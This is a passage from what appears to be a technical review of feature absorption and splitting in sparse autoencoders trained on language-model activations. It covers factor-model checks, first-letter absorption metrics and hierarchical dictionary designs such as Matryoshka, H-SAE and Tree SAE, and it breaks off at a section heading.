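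The contrast is clearer with more breeds. Suppose five equally common breeds make up all the dogs, and each breed's latent has absorbed the dog direction. The firing of any two breed latents correlates at −0.05, because no input in the example contains two breeds. Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.50, as if each loaded 0.71 on one general factor. A researcher analyzing the decoder directions would therefore find "dog", but could not tell from them whether any latent fires on all dogs. In a faithful dictionary, the dog latent does fire on all dogs, and the decoder directions have nothing in common. Kinds of deception can overlap, so their latents might correlate positively, but a researcher could not count on it.

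### A procedure for activations

A better approach is to look for the general factor in the activations themselves, then check whether the dictionary has a latent for it. This requires several indicators for each child concept, which take the place of test items. Each indicator is a direction in activation space, and a text's score on it is the projection of the text's activation onto that direction. There should be at least four children, with at least three indicators each, so that a higher-order model could fail to fit.

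A simple indicator for "labrador" is the average activation on texts about labradors minus the average on comparison texts. If the comparison texts contain no dogs, the difference includes both the dog direction and the labrador direction, but if they are about other dogs, the dog direction cancels out and the analysis will find no general factor even when the network has one. The comparison texts should also match the labrador texts in everything else, for instance by using the same sentences with only the animal changed. Otherwise all the indicators may share a direction for style, which would look like a general factor.

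Even a genuine general factor might represent "animal" instead of "dog". Scoring some texts about cats would help distinguish the two. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) recommends checks of this kind for any social measure derived from embeddings, and describes them as the best way to rule out topic and style as explanations.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of indicator can matter. They had 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which covered 16 traits such as empathy and loneliness. They gave a language model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to answer the others as that student would. They trained probes on the model's activations just before each answer to predict the student's real answer. They then compared the correlations among the 16 predicted traits across students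 with those in the students' own answers.

For the base version of Qwen 2.5 14B, the two sets of correlations matched closely ($r = 0.82$). Hsu and colleagues also computed a direction for each trait by contrasting high and low scores. The cosines between these directions barely matched the human correlations in the base model ($r = 0.13$) but matched them much better in the instruction-trained version ($r = 0.66$). Structure that is detectable with one type of indicator can therefore be undetectable with another in the same model.

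Probes can also inflate the correlations between traits. In the nine models that Hsu and colleagues probed, the correlations between predicted traits were 1.38 to 1.77 times as strong as the human ones, measured by the slope of a regression line. Some of this inflation came from the probes. When the researchers ran the same procedure on artificial data with known correlations, the slope was close to 1 when there was little noise but about 1.5 when there was a lot. An error of this size would badly distort the factor measures. If the correlations between groups in the nine-item ability test were 1.5 times as large and those within groups stayed the same, omega hierarchical would rise from 0.63 to 0.79 and ECV from 0.50 to about 0.75. Projections onto fixed directions should be less prone to this error than trained probes, but it would still be wise to run the whole procedure on artificial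 data that has no general factor.

Another false general factor comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that they cause a single direction to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models, and for 97% in GPT-2. An indicator at 84 degrees to this direction, almost perpendicular to it, would still get about 250 times as much variance from it as from everything else if the remaining variance were spread evenly. Every indicator would then appear to load on the same factor, which might reflect little more than a token's position in the text.

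Delisle and Tan remove this direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Researchers could also remove it before a factor analysis. Leaving out the first token of each text is enough for Llama 3.1 8B, where the direction's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stays at 99.7%. *Don't Ask* (2026) builds probes from contrasting texts and uses a different correction, dividing each entry of the difference by that entry's variance. Without this correction, some probes for Gemma 3 lost their signal or pointed the wrong way.

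The next step is to fit a single-factor model, a correlated-factors model, a higher-order model and a bifactor model to the projections, using texts that were not used to build the indicators. Good fit should count for little, because bifactor models fit too easily in large samples. Loadings that stayed about the same in a new set of texts would be more convincing. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* follows the usual sequence for a questionnaire given to heart patients, extracting a second-order factor, applying the Schmid-Leiman transformation, and then computing omega hierarchical and ECV. It uses values of 0.80 and 0.70 as rough guides for when a total score is meaningful, but nobody has shown that these guides suit activations.

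Finally, the researcher compares the general factor with the SAE's candidate parent latent. In the five-breed example, suppose each breed has three indicators, all built from comparison texts without dogs, and noise adds a variance of 0.10 to each projection. Omega hierarchical is then 0.94 and ECV is 0.84, so the activations contain a strong general factor. These values do not depend on the dictionary. The squared correlation between the dog latent and the presence of a dog is 1 if the latent is faithful, 0.75 if the labrador latent alone has absorbed the dog direction, and 0 if all five breed latents have absorbed it, because the dog latent then never fires.

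This comparison could help show whether a parent latent is missing because the SAE failed to learn it or because the network doesn't represent the parent concept. A strong general factor with no matching latent would suggest that the SAE failed. If the general factor were also weak, the network might represent only the children, though badly chosen indicators would give the same result. The researcher should also report the latent's recall for each child separately and repeat the comparison over several training runs. Delisle and Tan found that, on average, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most harmed GPT-2's predictions had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start.

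### What researchers have fitted to activations

Searches in December 2026 found no study that fitted a bifactor or higher-order model to the activations of a single network, or calculated omega hierarchical or ECV from them, so the procedure above is untested.

The nearest use of factor analysis is in *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), which divided the activation spaces of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into 1,000 to 32,000 regions and fitted a separate ten-factor model in each. Steering the language models' outputs with these factor models often worked better than steering with SAE latents. But each factor applies only within its own region, so none can be general. A broad concept such as emotion covers several neighbouring regions, and regions tend to become narrower as their number grows, much as latents do when features split. The factors are also Gaussian,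 so the data determine the space they span but not the individual factors.

Hsu and colleagues came closest to the data a bifactor model needs, with people as the observations, questionnaire items as the indicators and scores read from activations. They compared correlation matrices but did not fit a factor model to them. Their code and the students' answers are public, so other researchers could repeat the experiment and fit one. They would first need more items and more people, because Hsu and colleagues probed only two items for each trait, which is too few, and had 272 students, well short of the 500 people that Wen and colleagues recommend.

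## Absorption and splitting measured in language models

The factor-model procedure is untested on activations, but researchers have measured how often an SAE loses a general concept. Absorption appears where the concept's latent fails to activate on an example of the concept, so researchers need a concept whose examples they can list in full. The first letter of a word works well because they can list the words that begin with S, and "short" is a child of "starts with S" just as "labrador" is a child of "dog".

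### The spelling task

Chanin and colleagues made the first such measurements in 2024. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then prompted it for the first letter of a new word such as "dog". The model does this well for both short and long words. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at the new word, keeping a fifth of the words for testing. They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, for the latents whose encoder directions were closest to each probe. Most letters had one or two clear candidates.

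On average, no SAE's letter latents matched the probes' F1. At low L0, these latents rarely fired on wrong words but missed many right ones. At high L0, they missed few right words but often fired on wrong ones. The best L0 differed between letters.

In one SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 fires on most words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". The cosine between its decoder direction and the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

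To find out whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero, which is called ablation, and measured the change in

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \ne y} g_l$$

where $g_l$ is the raw score the model gives to letter $l$ as its answer, and $y$ is the correct letter. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5. They then removed the S-probe component from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, and its large effect disappeared. The model therefore reads the S of "short" from the S direction, which latent 1085 supplies. This is much stronger evidence than a cosine, though it concerns a single word.

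A related experiment tested whether turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another would change the model's answer. With the best SAEs on layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because turning off a latent that is already inactive has no effect. The experiment did not check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

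### Counting splits and absorbed words

A letter can legitimately have more than one latent, such as one for capital L and another for lower-case l. To avoid mistaking such splits for absorption, Chanin and colleagues used $k$-sparse probes, which may use only $k$ latents. They trained a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trained a new probe on those. If raising $k$ by one increased F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the added latent as part of a split.

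For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01. For N, no extra latent raised F1 by as much as 0.01. The exact cutoff of 0.03 therefore matters little, and Chanin and colleagues report that any value between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

The latents that pass this test are the letter's main latents. The absorption test examines words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. For each of these words, an approximate form of ablation ranks the other latents by their effect on $m$. The word counts as absorbed if the top latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is then

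$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words with the letter that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Suppose the probe recognises 500 words that begin with S. The main latents miss 80 of them, and 40 of those 80 meet both conditions. The absorption rate is then 8%, although the main latents miss 16% of the words.

The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Some of these capped the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty.

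These rates are probably underestimates. The test doesn't count words on which a main latent fires weakly or several latents together replace it. It also fails in late layers. By about layer 18 of 26, Gemma has copied the letter to the position where it produces its answer, so changing the activation at the original word no longer affects the answer.

### The SAEBench score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, replaced ablation with a simpler calculation that works at any layer. For each word, they measure how much each latent adds to the reconstruction along the letter probe's direction. Let $M$ be the total from the main latents, and $A$ the total from all other latents that add a positive amount. If $M$ is smaller than the activation's own component along the probe, the word's score is

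$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

and otherwise it is zero. The SAE's absorption score is the average over all the words that the probe classifies correctly. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a simple example with ten words that begin with S. If the main latent misses three of them and other latents supply the S direction there, the score is 30%.

The new SAEBench score also counts partial absorption. In the simulation where the parent's strength varied, a labrador input with a parent strength of 1.00 would score 0.78, which is the share of the parent direction that came from the child latent. The original rate would not count this input, because the parent latent still fires. The better measure depends on the threshold a monitor uses.

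With its default settings, the score can count interference as absorption. The formula allows for a minimum cosine, a minimum share of the probe component and a maximum number of absorbing latents, but the defaults effectively disable all three. Suppose the activation's component along the probe is 10, the main latent supplies 8, and forty unrelated latents add 0.05 each. The score is 2/10, or 20%, although no latent has absorbed the letter feature. $A$ excludes latents that subtract from the component, so small overlaps of opposite sign do not cancel.

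Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, absorption fell as L0 rose. More active latents would normally cause more interference, so this suggests that interference was not the main source of the scores. Absorption increased as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for one design. It also increased with size in Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had up to a million latents. This is evidence that larger dictionaries alone will not restore lost parents. However, Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the same amount of data regardless of size, so the larger ones may have needed more training.

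The patterns were quite different on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that small models represent spelling too weakly for this test to be informative.

### Scores on letters and on other concepts

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports absorption scores for GPT-2 small. It also extends the test to ten families of concepts in ordinary text: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Each family has between 4 and 16 members, and a probe for the family replaces the letter probe. The table shows the mean absorption scores for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each token.

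| Latents | Letters, L0 = 60 | Letters, L0 = 120 | Letters, L0 = 240 | Families, L0 = 60 | Families, L0 = 120 | Families, L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 11.0% | 13.8% | 15.4% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 59.1% |
| 24,576 | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% | 49.2% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| 49,152 | 12.0% | 13.2% | 19.3% | 38.7% | 50.2% | 58.6% |

Absorption also occurs outside spelling, in families, where the scores are two to four times as high as for letters. In a published SAE for a larger model, Mistral-7B, the mean score for letters was 66.1%, and 17.0% of cases were fully absorbed.

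This grid varies dictionary size and the cap independently, so it can test both theories of lost parents. Neither predicted recovery appears. Larger dictionaries do not consistently reduce the scores, and looser caps raise them, whereas on Gemma looser caps lower them.

Part of the reversal may come from the thresholds. Dalili and Mahdavi count at most three absorbing latents per word, each with a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe, and require that together they supply at least 40% of the probe component. They also report full absorption, where all the main latents are inactive, using a cosine cutoff of only 0.025. With 24,576 latents and an L0 of 60, full absorption for letters was 22.0%, but the mean score from the first measure was only 11.6%. If both measures counted the same latents, the mean could not be below 22.0%, because every fully absorbed word would score 1. The stricter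 cosine requirement must have excluded many real cases. Chanin and colleagues found that absorbing latents typically have cosines of about 0.05 to 0.15, so a cutoff of 0.1 falls in the middle of that range.

Full absorption in the TopK SAEs falls as the cap loosens, from 22.0% to 17.8% in the same dictionary. But in SAEs that apply the cap to a whole batch of tokens, it rises from 14.8% to 28.1%, so the thresholds cannot be the only explanation.

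### What the scores depend on

Researchers use the same name for measures with different rules. SAEBench describes its score as a version of the first-letter test, as do Dalili and Mahdavi, but one score counts every positive contribution and the other counts at most three large ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) adds the requirement that a latent reach an F1 of 0.4 to count as representing a letter. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), the SAEBench software also returns a separate "absorption fraction" for partial absorption. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the settings match.

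Every version also relies on a supervised probe, so it can detect the loss of a concept only if someone has labelled that concept. The probe's direction may also differ from the one the model uses. A probe for words starting with S may pick up other properties those words share, and a latent for one of these properties would then appear to represent the letter. Chanin and colleagues guard against this by counting a latent only if ablating it affects the model's answer. SAEBench dropped the ablations so that it could measure late layers, and it therefore lacks this safeguard.

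The choice of task can change which SAE looks best. With 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, a redesigned SAE had the most absorption of three designs on the letter task and the least on the family task. Letters are also unusual parent concepts, with only 26 categories and thousands of children, nearly all of them single words. An SAE chosen for its letter score could easily be the wrong one for detecting animals. Nobody has tested absorption on kinds of deception.

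Small differences between SAEs may also be noise. The family score of 52.7% in the table has a standard deviation of 18 points across three training runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six other SAEBench measures and found two of them unfit for use, partly because their scores got worse as an SAE trained. It left out absorption because that metric diagnoses one specific fault and does not measure overall quality. The audit also used artificial data in which 10,880 features form 128 trees and a child occurs only with its parent. This data would be good for testing absorption scores, because researchers would know every case in which a parent latent should fire.

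### Absorption in the opposite sense

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the reverse of what happens to "short". They mean that child concepts merge into a shared family direction, leaving the parent concept. For example, an SAE might have a latent for fruit but none for apples, bananas or pears, so it could still be used to monitor for fruit but not for apples specifically.

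Their theory starts with a parent direction $v$ of length 1 and a direction $v + \alpha r_i$ for each child. The $r_i$ also have length 1 and are perpendicular to $v$ and to one another, and $\alpha$ measures how distinctive the children are. When $k$ children are present, the activation is

$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ for every active latent. A dictionary of children reconstructs $x$ perfectly with $k$ latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent uses one latent but loses all the distinctive parts, at a cost of $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The parent-only dictionary is cheaper when

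$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, this boundary is 0.50 for two children and 0.33 for four. With one child there is no boundary, because the parent-only dictionary always has a higher loss. The theory therefore applies to inputs that contain several children at once, such as a shopping list, but not to inputs that mention only a labrador.

The child directions in this model already include the parent direction, as a latent does after first-letter absorption. A faithful dictionary would need $k+1$ latents, one for the parent and one for each child's distinctive part, so its loss is always $\lambda$ higher than that of the dictionary of children. The two senses of absorption are therefore compatible, because a small sparsity penalty favours removing the separate parent latent, while a much larger one favours keeping only the parent.

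Zhang and colleagues compared the costs directly in 30 artificial settings, and the switch always came within 15% of the predicted boundary. This mostly confirms the algebra, since it uses the same two costs. TopK SAEs trained on such data are a better test, and they switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept both a parent latent and latents for the children's distinctive parts.

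To test a real model, Zhang and colleagues took families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and examined public SAEs for Pythia-160M. They measured how well the decoder directions matched each family's shared direction and subtracted the average match for its children. This difference, or gap, should be smaller for families with a higher estimated boundary. On the 50 families used to develop the measure, the correlation between the boundary and the gap was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11, holding family size fixed. They then applied the same procedure, unchanged, to new families and found correlations of −0.61 for 75 families at layer 6 and −0.91 for 41 families at layer 11.

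They also replaced each family's children with children from other families, in 500 random draws. None of the draws produced a correlation as strong as the real one ($p = 0.002$, the lowest value possible with that many draws). The pattern therefore depends on real families, although the random groups did not match the real ones in word frequency and some other properties.

The gap result is weaker evidence for the theory itself. Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a different test, based on how often a single latent fired most strongly across a family's members. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or below and got +0.41, largely because of family size. They developed the gap measure only after this failure. With family size fixed, the estimated boundary depends mostly on $\alpha^2$, so the later result roughly means that families with more distinctive members have a less dominant shared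 direction, which many theories would predict. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations also raised the model's scores for the parent category by exactly as much as adding the child directions did, so the experiment could not distinguish the parent direction from the child directions.

### When the dictionary and the human list disagree

The first-letter and family tests assume that the human concept is also a feature of the model, which may be false for letters as well as for deception. Chanin suggests that "is the letter L" may just be a combination of a capital-L feature and a lower-case one. If so, two latents would be correct, and a single L latent would not match any feature of the model.

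Some concepts, such as the circle of weekdays, also need more than one dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi show a similar ring of months in Mistral-7B. They prove that when an SAE can activate fewer latents at once than such a feature has dimensions, the number of directions it needs grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks. In a simulation with 16-dimensional features, reducing the number of active latents from 64 to 32 raised the average number of latents per feature from 32 to 647 and made reconstruction much worse. This splitting came from the shape of the features, not from a lost parent.

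Relations between latents may not follow human categories either. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examined 916 pairs in which one feature seemed to contain another. In 99.6% of pairs, the two shared fewer than half of their top eight tokens, and the paper concludes that one feature predicts the context of the other without being a broader category. The low overlap is only weak evidence against a category relation, because the top tokens for an "animal" feature need not include "labrador".

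The "short" experiment shows how to test whether the model uses a particular concept or the concept is only a human category. Removing the S direction from the latent for "short" stopped that latent from affecting the spelling, which should not have happened if "starts with S" were only a human category. The model therefore has a shared S direction and uses it for "short", but the SAE's S latent fails to detect it. Researchers could repeat this test for each member of a family. If removing the shared direction matters for every member, the SAE has lost a feature that the model uses, and if it matters for none, the family is probably only a human category. A projection score such as SAEBench's cannot distinguish these cases, so the high scores for weekdays and animals could reflect either one.

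An absorbing dictionary can still reconstruct every activation perfectly, and in that sense it describes the model correctly. The label "starts with S" is wrong, but it would be accurate if it listed every exception. Researchers could write such a label for a first letter, but not for deception, because nobody has a full list of cases of deception.

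## Tests of dictionaries designed to keep parent concepts

An SAE absorbs a parent concept because doing so lowers its training loss, so the obvious remedy is to change the loss or the architecture. Since 2025, researchers have published several designs that could keep a "dog" latent firing on labradors. In most of them, the dog latent adds the dog direction to the reconstruction of a labrador alongside the labrador latent, as in a bifactor model. In others, the labrador latent supplies the dog direction and the parent is built from its children, which is closer to a higher-order model.

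### Nested prefixes

Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require the beginning of the list to reconstruct the activation without the rest. They call the result a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. Apart from a small term that keeps latents from going permanently silent, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert a - \hat a_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

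where $\hat a_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. In their main experiment $\mathcal{M}$ contained five sizes, from 2,048 to the full 65,536.

In the dog example, suppose the first prefix contains the dog latent and the second adds the labrador latent. If the dog latent fires on a labrador, as it should, the first prefix has a squared error of 1 because the labrador part is missing. If the dog latent has been absorbed, it does not fire, and the error is 2. Labradors are 5% of inputs, so absorption raises the average error by 0.05 and reduces the average L1 norm by about 0.03. Absorption therefore lowers the total loss only if the sparsity constant $\lambda$ is above about 1.7, whereas in an ordinary SAE any positive $\lambda$ is enough.

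This protection depends on the parent being in an earlier prefix than the child, which the loss does not directly enforce. The first prefix has few latents, so training fills it with the features that reduce error most, which tend to be common and strong. A rare parent such as deception could end up in the same late group as its children, where it would be no better protected than in an ordinary SAE.

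On artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, an ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped activating when their child features were present, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stayed active. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue and still had a latent that activated on all female words, including those names.

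The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had a first-letter absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, which caps the number of active latents across a batch of tokens. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train and explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70%, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE). At higher L0, replacing the activations with either SAE's reconstruction harmed the language model's predictions about equally.

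When Bussmann and colleagues used three prefixes instead of five, or gave the smaller prefixes less weight, reconstruction improved but absorption got worse. Using ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly compared with five but made reconstruction much worse. These results suggest that absorption depends on how strongly the loss pushes small prefixes to reconstruct the input on their own.

### What a narrow prefix mixes together

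A small prefix is a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries tend to merge correlated features, the error known as hedging. Suppose every dog belongs to one of three equally common breeds, whose directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are perpendicular to one another and to the dog direction $w_d$. If the first prefix has a single latent for all these inputs, the direction that minimises its error is proportional to

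$$w_d + \tfrac{1}{3}(w_1 + w_2 + w_3)$$

The latent fires on every dog, so it would pass an absorption test. But on a labrador it also adds a third of each of the other two breed directions. Later latents must correct this, so the labrador latent learns the labrador direction minus the average of all three breed directions. The three breed latents then have cosines of −0.5 with one another, although the true breed directions have cosines of zero.

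Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, observed an error of this kind. They adapted the artificial tree to have 11 parents, three of them with three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but gave siblings negative cosine similarities. Bussmann and colleagues, who drew the prefix lengths at random during training, had found only small errors in their own version, so the severity of the error may depend on such details.

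Hedging can mislead anyone who interprets the child latents. A latent that seems to represent "lies about prices" might actually represent "lies about prices and not about other things", so adding its direction to a model's activations could suppress other kinds of lie.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

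### Children behind a gate

A Matryoshka SAE has an order of latents but no record of which latent is whose parent. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build that record into the dictionary. Their H-SAE has a top level of ordinary latents, and each of these owns a small dictionary of 16 or 64 children. The reconstruction is

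$$\hat a = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \left( z_j\, d_j + c_j \right)$$

where $z_j d_j$ is the contribution of parent $j$ and $c_j$ is that of its best-matching child. With $k = 32$, the 32 strongest parents are active, and each activates one child. A child cannot fire while its parent is silent. The training loss also includes a small term for the error of the top level alone, so that parents have to represent something themselves instead of only choosing which children to consult.

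Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B as it processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. One parent latent responded to marriage and had children for divorce and engagement. Another responded to airports and had a child for US airports. As dictionaries grew, first-letter absorption rose more slowly in H-SAEs than in ordinary TopK SAEs.

Another test of the H-SAE used 1,000 English passages translated into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE. The H-SAE did better for all six pairs of languages. A latent that responds regardless of language is more general than one that responds only to French, so this result is useful evidence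 from outside the spelling task.

The gate stops a labrador child from firing without its own parent, but it doesn't stop another top-level latent from representing labradors and absorbing the dog direction. Each parent also activates exactly one child, so a lie that involves both forging a record and hiding a mistake would activate only one of the two matching children under a deception parent. HiSAE, a later design with a similar gate, allows several active children per parent, according to *Digging Deeper* (2026).

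The H-SAE also reconstructed activations much better than the ordinary SAE, but it had 64 active latents (32 parents with one child each), twice as many as the ordinary SAE. Another group later compared the two designs on image data, giving each 64 active latents and about 6,140 latents in total. The H-SAE reconstructed one set of activations slightly worse than the ordinary SAE and two others clearly worse. The extra active latents may therefore explain much of the original gain. The gate does ensure that the children add little computation, because the H-SAE computes only the small dictionaries whose parents are active.

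### A tree learned during training

Every parent in an H-SAE has the same number of children, whereas *Tree SAE* adjusts the number for each parent during training. It divides the latents into two or four layers, gives each latent at most one parent in an earlier layer, and keeps a latent inactive whenever its parent is inactive. At regular intervals during training, it moves children that have stopped firing to parents that are often active when reconstruction is poor. The loss is the Matryoshka loss with tree layers as the groups, so each layer must reconstruct the activation together with the layers before it.

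The experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had similar rates of absorption and splitting for first-letter features, both well below those of TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also explained more variance than the other two. But many of their latents never fired. *Tree SAE* attributes this to the rigid structure, and the reallocation only partly fixed it. Fewer than 3% of activations overlapped between siblings, so siblings mostly responded to different cases.

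*Tree SAE* also shows that it can be misleading to call one latent the parent of another because it fires whenever the other does. One latent had no recognisable meaning but fired on about 20% of tokens, so it passed this test as the parent of many unrelated latents. Another fired strongly on words such as "today" and "morning", and one of its supposed children fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which the parent fired only weakly. In a gated dictionary, training could produce such pairs directly, because a faint response from the parent is enough to open the gate.

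To exclude these cases, *Tree SAE* adds a second requirement. It trains a probe to recognise the inputs on which the child fires, then tests whether the decoder directions of the parent and child both point towards the probe's direction. The time latent met this requirement with its genuine children but not with the political one. In a test of 100 parent latents from each dictionary, a much larger share of pairs met both requirements in Tree SAEs than in the other designs.

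Neither requirement is enough by itself. If the probe finds the average labrador activation, $w_1 + w_2$, the dog latent has a cosine of 0.71 with it in both the faithful and the absorbing dictionary, so it passes the cosine check in both. Only the firing check shows that the dog latent in the absorbing dictionary does not fire on labradors.

### Parents built from their children

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, treat splitting as useful. They train four SAEs side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each latent's parent is the most similar latent in the next smaller SAE, except that the 20% with the weakest matches get no parent. They call the design HSAE, which is nearly the same name Muchane and colleagues use for theirs, so "feature forest", from the paper's subtitle, is a clearer label.

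Each SAE in the forest reconstructs the activation separately, so a parent and its children never add up in the same reconstruction. An extra loss term ties them together:

$$\lVert f_{\text{parent}} - \sum_{\text{children}} f_{\text{child}} \rVert_2^2$$

where each $f$ is a latent's value times its direction. Training also replaces some parents at random with the sum of their children. A dog latent should therefore equal whichever breed latent is active, as though "dog" had no content beyond its breeds. Every 5,000 steps the method updates the links.

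On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of about 50, the largest SAE in the forest had an absorption score of 7.8%, compared with 15.6% for an independently trained SAE of the same size. These scores are converted from the published ones so that lower is better. The forest SAE explained 71.0% of the variance and the independent SAE explained 71.2%. At 2,048 latents, the forest SAE had slightly more absorption than the independent one, 1.7% compared with 1.2%.

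These last figures suggest that a much simpler way to keep some parents is to train a small ordinary SAE and use it alongside a large one. The small one explained only 61% of the variance, but it rarely absorbed letters. The forest adds links that a researcher can follow from a general concept to look for its specific forms. It does not guarantee that the parent fires when the child does, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge exceptions.

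Meta-SAEs, which Patrick Leask and colleagues introduced in 2025, are the two-dictionary counterpart of a higher-order model: a second SAE learns from the decoder directions of the first. If $W$ holds those directions, the second SAE approximates it as $MV$, where $M$ holds the directions of "meta-latents" and $V$ the sparse weights that link them to ordinary latents. Substituting this into the first SAE's reconstruction gives

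$$a \approx W z \approx M\,(V z)$$

so $Vz$ scores each token on the meta-latents. In the absorbing dictionary from the dog example, a dog meta-latent would have a weight of 1 on the dog latent and 0.71 on the labrador latent. A labrador activates the second at 1.41, and 0.71 × 1.41 is 1, the same score as for any other dog. In principle, then, a meta-SAE could recover an absorbed parent from a dictionary that somebody has already trained.

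The design also shares a limitation of higher-order models. The labrador latent always supplies its dog and labrador parts in a fixed ratio, which is a version of the proportionality constraint. If the strengths of the two parts varied independently in the network, the dog score would be wrong by varying amounts. The second SAE also has its own sparsity objective, so it too could absorb parent concepts into their children.

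Using meta-SAEs to recover parents is an extrapolation, since Bussmann and colleagues used them to measure how much the latents' directions have in common. A meta-SAE with a quarter as many latents as the original dictionary, and four active at a time, explained 55% of the variance in the directions of a BatchTopK SAE with 36,864 latents, and 42% for a Matryoshka SAE of the same size. The lower figure is what one would expect if the Matryoshka SAE had moved parent directions out of the children and into latents of their own. However, merged features such as "red triangle" also produce shared directions, so the difference can't be attributed to parents alone.

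### Extracting features one at a time

Unlike an ordinary encoder, which computes all the latents at once, the matching pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues selects them one at a time. At each step, it finds the dictionary direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. Given $w_1 + w_2$, it might pick "dog" first, leaving the part particular to labradors. The second latent would then describe how labradors differ from other dogs, much as a specific factor describes what the general factor leaves unexplained.

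On the artificial tree with 11 parents, the matching pursuit SAE was the only design that recovered both the separation between levels and the relations among siblings, as long as the siblings' directions did not overlap too much. It also reconstructed the activations of four vision models better than the other SAEs did at the same sparsity. In CLIP, a model of images and captions, ordinary SAEs tended to learn separate latents for pictures and text, while many matching pursuit latents responded to both.

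The matching pursuit encoder does not prevent absorption once the dictionary contains the direction $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$. That direction matches a labrador perfectly, so the encoder picks it first, no residual remains, and the dog latent stays inactive. A limit on the number of steps favors this as much as a cap on active latents does. In the GPT-2 experiments in *Tree SAE*, matching pursuit SAEs absorbed and split letters much more than TopK SAEs did, though they had the best reconstruction. Costa and colleagues say they meant the design as a tool for studying certain structures, not as a superior SAE.

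### A penalty across many inputs

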